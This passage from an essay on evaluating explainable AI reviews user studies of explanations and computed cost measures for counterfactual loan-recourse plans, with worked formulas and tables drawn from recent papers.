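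The researchers' predictions provide some support for the premise about designers' guesses. They made five predictions in each of the two experiments, and the data did not support five of the ten. Four of those five concerned how users would rate the explanations. For example, the researchers expected placebic explanations to be more satisfying than no explanation, but users did not rate them as more satisfying in either experiment.

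The goal in both experiments was learning. Someone with a different goal might reasonably be satisfied with very little explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that a patient may only want confirmation that a prescribed drug treats her condition, without the chemistry. In that case, an equal rating is misleading only if the evaluator takes it as evidence that people can make better decisions.

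### When the task changes the result

An older experiment showed that even the choice of task can reverse what users say. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with the real decision it was supposed to represent. The paper calls such simplified tasks "proxy tasks". People perform them, unlike a proxy such as sparsity, which a computer calculates.

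Participants saw 24 pictures of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave two kinds of explanation. The inductive kind showed four similar meals, and participants had to work out what the meals had in common. The deductive kind listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

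In the simplified task, 183 crowd workers saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 had recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

Of the people who did the simplified task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Of those who did the real task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. A researcher who had run only the simplified task would have recommended the explanation that users of the real system liked less.

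Participants' preference in the real task was also a poor guide to their performance. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredients. They preferred and trusted the ingredient explanation, even though it left them more likely to accept a mistake. When the AI was right, the choice of explanation made no significant difference.

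Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, and they preferred the kind that took less effort. In the real task, they could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation. The loan officer with an applicant on the phone could do the same, so a test that makes her study every explanation can't show whether she would read one at work.

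A further test suggests that observing people closely can have a similar effect. Eleven participants, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the simplified task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations, but eleven people from a different population can't establish this.

The main experiments have limits too. Over all 24 meals, the two kinds of explanation led to about the same accuracy, so people's preferences were misleading only about catching errors. Participants without AI answered a yes-or-no question correctly 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The participants had little knowledge to check the AI with, and a nutritionist might have used either explanation quite differently. Few researchers in this field repeat their experiments, but Buçinca and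 colleagues repeated both of theirs with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Together with the placebic experiments, these results mean that the fourth premise needs a qualification. How people use an explanation can show whether it suits their needs, if the test task resembles their own, but what they say about it is much weaker evidence.

### Plausible explanations, stand-in users and small samples

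An explanation can also score well in a user study because it sounds right. In research that Buçinca and colleagues cite, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they received misleading explanations as when they received truthful ones that revealed the bias. Conversely, an accurate explanation could score poorly because it exposes a real fault in the model. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) repeats a warning from an earlier analysis of 97 user studies that people may express their dislike of a model by giving its explanations low ratings.

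Researchers can answer this objection by testing correctness separately, before the user study. They can usually measure how faithful an explanation is to the model without users. If they then discard the unfaithful explanations, participants can't choose a false one because it is comforting. Participants will still prefer easy explanations, which is a reason to include cases where the model is wrong and record whether people notice.

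A more basic problem is that the participants are often not the intended users. In 33 of the 77 studies in the 2024 review (43%), they were lay people testing systems that weren't designed for them. Suh and colleagues found that many papers relied on college students, even when the intended users were pilots or doctors. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 healthcare papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background evaluating a system for predicting breast cancer.

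Stand-ins for users are acceptable for some questions. If crowd workers can't understand a sentence, most refused applicants probably won't either. But a study of context examines how an explanation relates to the user's situation, and replacing the user changes that situation. A crowd worker who imagines that a bank has refused her has no real debts to clear and no reason to care about the answer next week. Her responses, like a computed measure, are a substitute for those of real applicants and need to be checked against them.

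Researchers can recruit participants who more closely resemble a system's real users. For the welfare system, Wijekoon and colleagues looked for people over 30 in households of three or more, who lived in social or affordable rented housing and were in part-time work, about to start a job or out of work. These participants probably knew much more about claiming benefits than the average crowd worker, but the application they read about was still not their own.

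The usual defence of stand-ins is cost, which varies widely between types of study. Buçinca and colleagues paid their workers $2 each for the simplified task and $5 for the real one, so pay for the two main experiments came to less than $1,000 before fees. Doctors and loan officers cost far more and have little time. The studies with expert users in the 2024 review had 24 participants on average, and the smallest had two. If researchers divide 24 people into two equal groups, they can reliably detect only a very large difference (roughly 1.2 standard deviations). An explanation could help experts a fair amount without the study detecting it.

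Suh and colleagues answer that machine learning researchers already rely on popular test datasets that took a long time to collect, contain human biases and may not match the intended use. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects user studies because no sample is perfect, but it doesn't help a hospital that can find only six suitable doctors to take part.

Results are also hard to compare or repeat. Only 19 of the 73 papers in the 2024 review used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used, and even those varied in how they applied it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) also reports that many researchers invent their own methods. Some papers leave out basic facts. Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with a human study, 13 of which didn't give the number of participants. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had to exclude 19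 healthcare papers because details of the user study were missing. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) calls for standard reporting guidelines for this reason.

Poor questions add to the problem. Suh and colleagues found studies that only asked people whether they thought a method was explainable. Others asked participants to choose between the new method's explanation and one with grammatical or logical errors, a comparison that almost any competent explanation would win.

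In the analysis of 97 studies, the effect of explanations on trust and satisfaction remained unclear. The more consistent finding was that explanations tended to increase people's belief that they understood the system, but people can be wrong about how well they understand it.

### Testing on people who face real decisions

Studies with real users doing real tasks avoid many of these problems, but they can harm the participants. If a bank sent useful explanations to half of its rejected applicants and placebic ones to the rest, someone in the second group might spend a year without a loan she could have gotten by closing two credit cards. A doctor who receives a misleading explanation might give a patient the wrong treatment.

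Suh and colleagues compare explanations to medicines, which companies can't responsibly sell based on theory and laboratory results alone. The comparison also helps with the ethical question. In many drug trials, the control group receives the standard treatment. A bank could similarly compare a new explanation with the letter it already sends, so that no applicant would get less information than before. The bank could also ask for consent and stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse.

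For medical systems, researchers can use old cases whose outcomes they already know, so that no patient's treatment depends on the experiment. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a doctor who knows that the patient's treatment is over may read more slowly and worry less. That loss of realism is often acceptable, particularly in a first test.

Skipping a trial does not remove the risk to applicants or patients. If a bank introduces an untested explanation, applicants still act on it. Some may act on bad advice, and the bank won't have set up a comparison that would let it find out.

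### Which user studies the argument supports

The argument supports testing context in the full sense through studies in which intended users pursue their own purposes and researchers record what they do. In the loan example, researchers would follow refused applicants for long enough to see who acts on the explanation and who obtains credit. They would also record loan officers' decisions under normal time pressure, including enough of the model's mistakes to see whether the officers catch them. Where it would harm nobody, a placebic control group shows whether an improvement came from the explanation's content or just from the presence of a message on the screen.

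Prediction tasks with lay participants support only the conclusion that people can understand an explanation when they pay attention to it. A bank can reasonably test on crowd workers whether the public understands "revolving utilisation", but it can't learn from them whether paying down a credit card is practical for the applicants it refuses.

Interviews are most useful before this testing, when nobody yet knows which needs to test for. An applicant may mention that she wants to contest the decision, which a score for how well she predicts the model's output would not reveal. Such qualitative work is fairly uncommon. In a survey of 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022, cited in the 2024 field study, 27 were purely qualitative and 126 purely quantitative.

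The target outcome of an evaluation is the result in real users that it is supposed to predict. Ratings are the right measure when that outcome is an opinion or a feeling. For example, a bank that wants refused applicants to feel it treated them with respect has to ask them whether they do, but if it wants them to get a loan next time, it should count how many of them get one.

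## Pragmatism as a cost computed from domain knowledge

Following refused applicants until they obtain credit can take a year or more. A bank that must choose between two explanations this week could instead estimate how hard each would be to act on. The pragmatism measure is such an estimate. Researchers build it in different ways, but most versions start from the same simple sum.

### The formula and the loan case

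A counterfactual explanation amounts to a plan, which lists the inputs an applicant would have to change and by how much. The cost of the plan is the total cost of its changes:

cost = Σ wᵢ × |Δᵢ|

For each input *i* in the plan, |Δᵢ| is the size of the change and wᵢ is its difficulty weight. The weight is infinite if the applicant can't make the change, so one impossible change makes the whole plan's cost infinite.

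Pounds, credit cards and years are different units, so evaluators normalise the changes first, for example by dividing each one by the range of that input in the data. If incomes in the bank's data range from £20,000 to £50,000, a rise from £30,000 to £45,000 has a normalised size of 15,000 / 30,000 = 0.5.

Suppose three plans would each turn a loan refusal into an approval. Plan A raises the applicant's income by 0.5. Plan B cuts her debt by 0.4 and her number of credit cards by 0.3. Plan C lowers her age by 0.2. A lending expert has set the weights at 3 for income, 1 for debt, 0.5 for cards and infinity for a lower age.

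| Plan | Unweighted distance | Cost with the bank's weights | Cost if she has overtime on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: income | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B: debt and cards | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | (1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C: age | 0.2 | infinite | infinite |

Without weights, Plan C looks best because it is the smallest change. The weights rule out Plan C and give Plan B the lowest cost. But if the applicant's employer has offered her overtime, a weight of 0.8 for income might describe her better than 3. Plan A's cost is then only 0.4, and the bank should recommend it.

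These costs have no unit, so they are useful only for comparing plans. They also depend on the normalisation as much as on the weights. If one person with an income of £500,000 applied to the bank, the range would grow to £480,000 and the same £15,000 rise would be normalised to about 0.03. At a weight of 3, Plan A's cost would then be about 0.09, lower than Plan B's, although the first applicant's circumstances had not changed. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to know what scale they apply to.

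A single weight per input also gives a rise in that input the same cost as an equal fall. Beretta (2026) objects in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that improving one's position normally takes more effort than letting it get worse. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, avoid this by giving every move between two values its own cost. This cost ranges from 0 (no effort) to 1 (the greatest difficulty), or is infinite if the move is impossible. Going from a bachelor's degree to a master's then has a finite cost, while the reverse move has an infinite one.

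### Rules and percentiles

The infinite weights are the easiest to set. Ustun and colleagues' rules about which inputs a person can change are enough to exclude Plan C, but they don't help to choose between Plans A and B, because they permit both.

Ustun and colleagues compared permitted changes using percentiles, which show where a value stands in the population. In the simplest version, which Beretta describes, moving from *x* to *y* has a cost of |P(x) − P(y)|, where P is the share of people at or below a value. In Beretta's example, a bank tells two people to earn $700 more a month. One earns $8,000 and the other $1,200. The plain distance is the same for both, but the raise is 9% of the higher salary and 58% of the lower one. The lower earner would probably have to overtake many more people, so their percentile cost would be higher.

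There is also a logarithmic version, which Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023), in *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, take from Ustun and colleagues. They print it with the fraction the other way up, which would give an increase a negative cost. With a positive cost for an increase, it is:

cost = ln[(1 − Q(old value)) / (1 − Q(new value))]

Here Q is the percentile written as a fraction. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a cost of ln(0.10 / 0.05) ≈ 0.69, because it halves the share of people still ahead. Moving from the 10th to the 15th has a cost of ln(0.90 / 0.85) ≈ 0.06. The simple version gives both moves a cost of 0.05. Both formulas are reasonable, but the first move looks about twelve times as hard as the second under one and equally hard under the other.

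Percentiles are easy to compute because they need only data, but they measure how common a value is, not how hard it is to reach. If most applicants have between two and four credit cards, someone who goes from four to two moves past most of them, though this may take only two phone calls. Becoming ten years younger is impossible but would be only a modest shift in percentile, so an evaluator who uses percentiles still needs the rules.

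### Weights from expert comparisons

Loan officers and debt advisers know about difficulties that percentiles miss. However, as Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, point out, even experts find it hard to put a precise number on how difficult an input is to change. They can much more easily say which of two inputs is harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore propose surveying experts about pairs of inputs and converting the answers into weights with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

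pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

The probability that an expert calls input *i* harder to change than input *j* is pᵢⱼ, and βᵢ and βⱼ are the costs of the two inputs. Suppose 80 of 100 experts call income harder to change than debt, so p = 0.8. Dividing p by 1 − p removes the denominators:

p / (1 − p) = e^(β_income − β_debt)

β_income − β_debt = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The size of the difference depends entirely on how much the experts disagree. If all 100 gave the same answer, the formula would require ln(1 / 0), which has no finite value, so the estimate would have to rely on a prior assumption about plausible costs. Experts can also all agree when the difference in difficulty is small, as they would that repaying £1,100 is harder than repaying £1,000. The model gives sensible weights only if agreement rises with the gap in difficulty, and does so in the same way for every pair of inputs.

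The order of difficulty alone is not enough to determine which plan is easier. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a 28-year-old with an income of $2,000 who asks for a $12,000 loan. One plan is to wait until age 31 and ask for $10,000. The other is to move to the suburbs and earn $3,000. Suppose the loan amount is the easiest input to change, followed by address, income and age. If their ease scores (e^β, with β now standing for ease instead of cost) are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first plan has a 55% chance of being the easier one. If the scores are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the chance is 32%, so the second plan is better even though the order of the inputs is the same.

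### The constant that comparisons leave open

Even a perfect survey of this kind doesn't fully determine the weights. The formula for pᵢⱼ depends only on the difference βᵢ − βⱼ, so adding the same constant to every β leaves every predicted answer unchanged.

This matters because plans can change different numbers of inputs. Rawal and Lakkaraju's 2020 method computes a plan's feature cost by adding the β values of the inputs it changes, and it totals the sizes of the changes separately. The constant is therefore added once for Plan A, which changes only income, and twice for Plan B, which changes two inputs.

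| Weights for income, debt and cards | Plan A: income | Plan B: debt and cards | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39, 0, −0.5 | 1.39 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | B |
| The same weights plus 2: 3.39, 2, 1.5 | 3.39 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | A |

Both rows fit the same survey equally well but lead to opposite advice. Multiplying each weight by the size of the change, as in the formula at the start, doesn't remove the problem, because with the sizes from the loan case, the order still reverses once the added constant exceeds about 4.2. The first row also contains a negative weight, which would mean that closing more credit cards makes a plan easier.

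One fix is to use e^β as the weight instead of β. Income, debt and cards then have weights of 4, 1 and about 0.6. Adding a constant to every β now multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it can't change which plan has the lower cost. But this also assumes that if four experts say income is harder to change than debt for every one who disagrees, income is four times as hard to change.

Another solution would be to ask experts about whole plans of different lengths, such as whether raising income is harder than reducing both debt and cards. Rawal and Lakkaraju's 2024 paper also proposes comparing whole plans, but its reason is that some comparisons between single inputs are absurd, such as whether race or national origin is easier to change. In their formula, the probability that one plan is easier than another is the average of the probabilities for each pair of inputs across the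 two plans. The constant cancels out of every pair, so it remains unknown. The average also ignores the number of changes, so a plan with ten equally hard changes would tie with a plan that has only one of them.

Rawal and Lakkaraju did not survey experts for either paper. In 2020 they drew a random probability for each pair of inputs, so the resulting weights contain no information about real borrowers. In 2024 they invented the weights, generated comparisons from them and checked how closely their method recovered the originals. This is a reasonable test of the algorithm, but it leaves open the practical question of whether loan officers' answers would produce weights that describe their customers.

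The 2020 experiments are also limited as evidence for the measure because Rawal and Lakkaraju's method was designed to keep average feature cost low. It always produced the plans with the lowest such cost across three datasets and three types of model. Yadav and colleagues criticise the common practice of using one cost function both to generate plans and to evaluate them. A bank that did this would learn how well its software minimises the cost, but not whether the cost is right.

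### Allowing for differences between applicants

A shared set of weights assumes that two people with the same file would find each change equally hard. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes an applicant whose monthly expenses are high because of a recent illness. The bank can't see the reason from the file and might advise the applicant to reduce those expenses. Beretta mentions caring responsibilities, access to transport and local job opportunities as other examples.

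De Toni and colleagues call the resulting loss *regret*. It is the cost of the recommended plan minus the cost of the best plan, both calculated from the person's true weights. For the applicant with overtime on offer, the shared weights lead to Plan B at 0.55 when she could have had Plan A at 0.4, so her regret is 0.15. An applicant whose true weights match the shared ones has no regret.

If the bank doesn't know an applicant's weights, it can consider a range of them. Yadav and colleagues generate many hypothetical cost functions. For each, they randomly choose which inputs the person is willing to change and how strongly the person prefers to change each one. The cost of a change depends partly on percentiles and partly on the number of steps, such as the two steps from high school to a master's degree, and is lower for inputs the person prefers to change. They then look for a small set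 of plans that includes a low-cost option under most of these cost functions.

Suppose half of the refused applicants have an income weight of 3 and the other half 0.8. If the bank offers only Plan A, the average cost is (1.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.95. If it offers only Plan B, the average is 0.55. If it offers both and each applicant picks the plan with the lower cost for them, the average falls to (0.55 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.475, and the bank doesn't have to know which half an applicant is in.

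Yadav and colleagues counted a simulated user as satisfied if at least one plan cost less than a set threshold. On data about incomes and criminal defendants, their method satisfied up to 26 percentage points more of these users than the best competing method. In a separate evaluation, human participants preferred its plans 57% of the time, compared with 25% for the strongest competitor. The result for simulated users depends on the distribution of preferences the researchers assumed. They found that the method still worked well under several other distributions, which they had also made up.

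An evaluator can use the same idea without generating new plans. The bank could calculate the share of plausible weightings under which a letter contains at least one affordable plan, instead of giving the letter a single cost. This would show that a letter with only Plan B serves some applicants less well, which a single cost of 0.55 conceals.

The bank can also ask the applicant. PEAR, a system by De Toni and colleagues, starts with a probability distribution over a person's possible weights. It shows the person a set of plans, typically two to four, and asks which one they would choose. It selects the set for which the person's answer should be most informative, updates the distribution after each answer, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. Because PEAR allows for people making mistakes, an applicant who chooses Plan A over Plan B reveals only that 0.5 × w_income is probably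 below 0.55, so her income weight is probably below 1.1. De Toni and colleagues report plans with costs up to 50% lower than those from non-personalized methods, after a handful of questions.

Yetukuri and colleagues let users state their preferences directly. A user can specify, for instance, that 80% of the effort should go into changing the length of the loan and 20% into changing the amount. She can also set limits on each input and rank changes such as finding a guarantor or a co-applicant. If she states no preferences, the system uses defaults from an expert. In a survey of 40 people, 60% said they would rather state preferences about individual inputs than receive either one plan or several standard ones.

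### What happens when applicants rule changes out

A plan the rules permit may still be impossible for a particular person. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) separates hard constraints, which are changes a person can't make, from soft constraints, which are changes they would find more or less difficult. It represents soft constraints with individual weights, similar to the income weight of 0.8 for the applicant with overtime.

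They measured the effect of hard constraints on partly synthetic loan data with four inputs that applicants can generally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Each simulated applicant could change only a random selection of these. One method searched exhaustively for plans, using full knowledge of how the inputs affect one another. It could recommend only plausible plans, those leading to a profile at least as common in the population as the applicant's current one. The other method was a neural network trained to favor plausible plans but not limited to them.

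| Inputs each applicant can change | Search: applicants with a plan that works | Network: applicants with a plan that works | Network: applicants with a plausible plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When two inputs could be changed, the search could help only about half of the applicants. The network still found plans that reversed the decision for nearly everyone, but about half of those plans led to unusual profiles that might be hard to reach.

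The average cost hardly reflected any of this. For the exhaustive search, it rose only from 0.057 with four changeable inputs to 0.077 with one, because the average included only plans that worked. It left out applicants without a plan, whose cost is effectively infinite. The same problem affects Rawal and Lakkaraju's averages. With one type of model on German credit data, their method had an average cost of 1.09, but its plans worked for only 40% of the refused applicants. Anyone who reports an average pragmatism score should therefore also report how many people it leaves out.

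Soft constraints caused less damage. When simulated applicants ranked the four inputs by difficulty, using their rankings as weights did not reduce the share of working plans that the search found. The weights lowered the share of applicants whose plan included a change they ranked among the hardest from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the weights increased down the ranking. With the network, that share fell from 85% to 3–4%, but the share of applicants with plausible plans also fell, from 89% to between 53% and 63%.

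Some people still received the hardest changes, so a bank that asks only for rankings could recommend something impossible to an applicant who had no way to rule it out. Budde and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to distinguish "hard" from "impossible". They also note that if applicants rule out too much, the bank may have nothing to recommend.

Individual constraints can also reveal unfairness that shared weights hide. Budde and colleagues created a population in which race had no effect on anyone's income, savings or credit decision. It affected only which two inputs a person was likely to be able to change. Most white applicants could typically change income and savings, and most non-white applicants could typically change the loan's amount and duration. An evaluation that gave everyone the same options would have missed the resulting gaps between the groups in cost and plausibility.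 Because the profiles were deliberately simplified and the researchers generated all the preferences, the experiment can't show how large such gaps are among real borrowers.

### Whether an elicited cost still replaces users

If the weights come from the applicant, it is debatable whether the bank is still evaluating its explanations without users, and the answer depends on what she does. If she rates the difficulty of each change before the bank generates any explanation, she contributes information about herself to the measure but doesn't test the explanations. The bank can then score thousands of possible plans for her without showing her any of them.

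PEAR is closer to a user study, because the applicant sees actual plans and her choices between them are judgements about the recommendations. A bank that used these choices as evidence that its plans suit people would be running a user study on stated preferences, even if it used software to ask the questions.

In both cases the weights are no longer domain knowledge in the sense of being known before anyone consults users. Weights from loan officers still are, because loan officers don't receive the explanation. Elicitation can therefore replace repeated testing with users, but it still requires some contact with them. It also introduces a new source of error, because applicants can misjudge how hard it would be to earn more or spend less. This can happen even if they answer truthfully, as Budde and colleagues plausibly assume they will, since false answers would only get them worse advice.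 We therefore need separate evidence that people act as the costs predict.

Beretta goes further and removes the preset cost. In Feature Space Navigator, an interactive tool that Beretta helped develop, applicants move a slider for each input and watch how the model's prediction changes. In one example, a user asks for a smaller loan, finds that this isn't enough, and gets approved after also changing the loan's duration. The user decides which changes are acceptable without stating a weight. Because this leaves no cost function for scoring the result, Beretta accepts that evaluating the tool requires a user study.

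### Side effects between changes

The basic formula treats every change in a plan as separate work. Suppose a plan raises income by 0.3 and savings by 0.2, with weights of 3 and 2. The formula gives a cost of 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. But if earning more would itself increase the applicant's savings by 0.2, she only has to raise her income, and the cost should be 0.9. Beretta argues that in a causal version of the measure, the cost should depend only on people's actions, not on the effects of those actions.

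Side effects can also make a plan fail, as when a new job raises the applicant's income but resets her time with an employer. A cost of 1.5 might then fairly estimate how hard the job was to find, even though the plan didn't work. Correcting for this requires the kind of causal model that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera call for.

De Toni and colleagues take a more modest approach. They leave aside how one input changes another and consider only how it changes the other's cost. Getting a degree, for instance, may make it easier to find a better-paid job. In their model, the cost of changing input *k* is:

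cost = wₖ|Δₖ| + Σ wⱼₖ sⱼ

The first term is the usual weight times the size of the change. The second adds the influence of each related input *j*, where sⱼ is its current value and wⱼₖ is the strength of the link. A negative link makes the change easier.

In the paper's worked example, two inputs both start at 1 and the person wants to raise both to 2. The weights are 1 and 0.5, and the first input affects the cost of changing the second with a link of 1. Raising only the first costs 1 × 1 = 1. Raising only the second costs (0.5 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 1.5. If the person raises the first and then the second, the total is 1 + (0.5 + 2) = 3.5, because the first input now has a value of 2. In the opposite order, the total is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The cost of the same two changes can therefore depend on their order, which the basic formula can't represent.

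De Toni and colleagues argue that these links are easier to learn than a full causal model. An applicant can say whether a degree would make it easier for her to get a raise, but it is much harder to find out how much the degree would increase her salary. But their approach doesn't solve the problem of the new job and the lost time with an employer, because it assumes that each action changes only its own input.

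### Costs that depend on time

Two plans may require similar effort but take very different lengths of time. Beretta illustrates this with a causal model in which education improves skills and skills increase salary. If education has a strong enough effect on skills, a method that minimises cost may recommend going to college instead of taking a short training course, because the model doesn't include how long college takes. Beretta suspects that causal methods favour changes at the start of long causal chains for this reason.

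The proposed remedy is to add a cost for time:

total cost = cost of the changes + λ × time

The parameter λ represents how much a person minds waiting. Suppose Plan A takes a year, because the applicant with overtime on offer needs that long on higher payslips before the bank will count her new income, while Plan B takes two months. If time is in years, Plan A costs 0.4 + λ and Plan B costs 0.55 + λ/6, so Plan B is better when λ is above 0.18. Beretta notes that λ may differ between groups and could be higher for older people, who have less time before retirement to recover financially.

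The time can be hard to define when an action affects the outcome through several routes. Suppose 60% of a plan's effect on the credit score comes through a route that takes three years, and the other 40% through one that takes one year. Beretta's simpler rule uses the longest route, which gives three years. An alternative weights each route by its share of the effect and gives 2.2 years. The longest route is the safer choice if the applicant needs the whole effect to pass the threshold, but it can overstate the wait if most of the effect arrives early.

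A fixed time limit works better than a gradual penalty for someone with a deadline. If the applicant needs the loan within six months, Plan A takes too long, so its cost should be infinite, as it would be for a plan that required her to become younger.

The weights can also go out of date. Beretta describes a bank whose cost function treats a degree as easier to obtain than a new job, while its customers consistently choose to change jobs. If the bank never updated the function, it would keep making the wrong recommendation. An individual weight can go out of date even faster. If the employer withdraws the overtime, the applicant's income weight returns to 3 and the cost of Plan A rises from 0.4 to 1.5, possibly before the bank's letter reaches her.

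## How well computed measures match what users do and say

Even a carefully built cost may not predict what people think of a plan, or whether they would carry it out. Several studies have compared computed measures with people's responses, and most report poor agreement. But these studies often merge three separate questions:

- Does a *generic distance*, which treats all inputs alike, predict how people respond?
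- Does a *domain-based cost*, which reflects how hard each input is to change, predict it any better?
- Are people's ratings the right thing to predict?

The pragmatism measure is a domain-based cost, so a failure of generic distance is not evidence against it. If every applicant rejected Plan C, which requires a small but impossible change in age, the domain-based cost would have matched their choices even though generic distance did not.

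### Seven standard metrics and rated quality

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven common metrics with people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations, all generated by the same method. Thirty of the explanations were about whether a mushroom was edible, 30 about a person's obesity level, and 25 about heart disease.

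Liedeker and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and analysed the answers of 167. Each participant saw 12 explanations, each a table comparing the original case with the changed one. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into a single quality score.

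| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of inputs that change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the changed case to the five most similar cases in the training data |
| Diversity | How independent the changed inputs are of one another |
| Oracle score | The probability the model gives the new outcome, multiplied by the probability a second model gives it |
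| Trust score | The changed case's distance from the nearest other class, divided by its distance from its own predicted class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the model's top five inputs belongs to inputs that change |

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (*r* = 0.307, *p* = 0.004), accounting for about 9% of the variation in quality scores. The other six correlations were all smaller than 0.1.

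The results also varied between datasets. For mushrooms, ratings had moderate to strong negative correlations with sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity (from −0.38 to −0.64). For obesity levels, most correlations were positive, and those for diversity, trust score and completeness were between 0.37 and 0.52. No metric correlated significantly with ratings of the heart disease explanations. Pooling the datasets could hide real relationships, because opposite correlations, such as those for diversity, can cancel out.

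The direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers meant better ratings. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations. Their published averages, such as 1.87 for understandability, look unreversed, since otherwise participants would have found most of the explanations hard to understand. If the correlations also used the original scale, people preferred larger changes to mushrooms, and explanations with higher trust scores received worse ratings. The overall relationship is weak either way.

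Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics, using five types of statistical model. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Linear models averaged −1.25. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best but averaged −0.47. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the case the paper illustrates, the best random forest used three metrics and reached 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse. Even 0.33 probably overstates how well the metrics predict satisfaction, because it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

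The study was too small to rule out moderate correlations. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably argue that a metric good enough to replace human judgement would have produced a large effect. But a metric with a correlation of 0.4, which this experiment could easily have missed, could still help a bank discard its worst explanations before a user study.

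Two other features of the data would have weakened any correlation. Participants often disagreed, so even the averages contained a lot of noise. The 85 explanations also received very similar quality scores, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale, which left little variation for a metric to predict. On the other hand, the researchers calculated 126 correlations within the datasets, and about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if there were no real relationships.

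None of the seven metrics measures how hard a change would be to make. That idea hardly applies to mushrooms, because a reader of the explanation can't change how a mushroom smells. Liedeker and colleagues note that actionability may affect people's judgements and that current metrics don't capture it. Their results are therefore evidence against generic metrics but have little bearing on the pragmatism measure.

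### Closer plans and willingness to act

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, ran an experiment much closer to the refused applicant's situation. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income and submitted 16 real facts about themselves, such as their education, job title and working hours. Two weeks later, they all received a refusal and five plans for getting the loan.

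The researchers took the plans from a pool of 4,057 profiles, using only people whose income would have been high enough for the loan. One plan had the fewest changes and another had the smallest total change. The other three were picked at random so that participants would also see demanding plans. Participants then rated each plan from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and on whether they would carry it out.

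How reasonable people found a plan as an explanation had no significant relationship with the number of changes (*p* = 1.00) or their total size (*p* = 0.347), but their willingness to act on it was related to both (*p* < 0.001). Willingness was highest for the closest plans, fell as the distance grew, and then levelled off. A bank could therefore use distance to separate a plan with very small changes from the rest, but not to choose between two demanding plans.

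Tominaga and colleagues found that people were more willing to act on plans with few or small changes than on any others, and judged them neither more nor less reasonable as explanations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites this experiment as evidence that people rated such plans poorly.

Participants' comments help explain the difference. Some didn't believe that such a small change could be the reason for a refusal. One participant, whose plan was to go from a junior college qualification to a university degree, wrote "That's it?" Another received a plan with ten changes, including a rise from ordinary employee to company president, and gave it the top score as an explanation because the two careers were so different. The plan would be hard to carry out, but it gave the participant a believable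 reason for the refusal.

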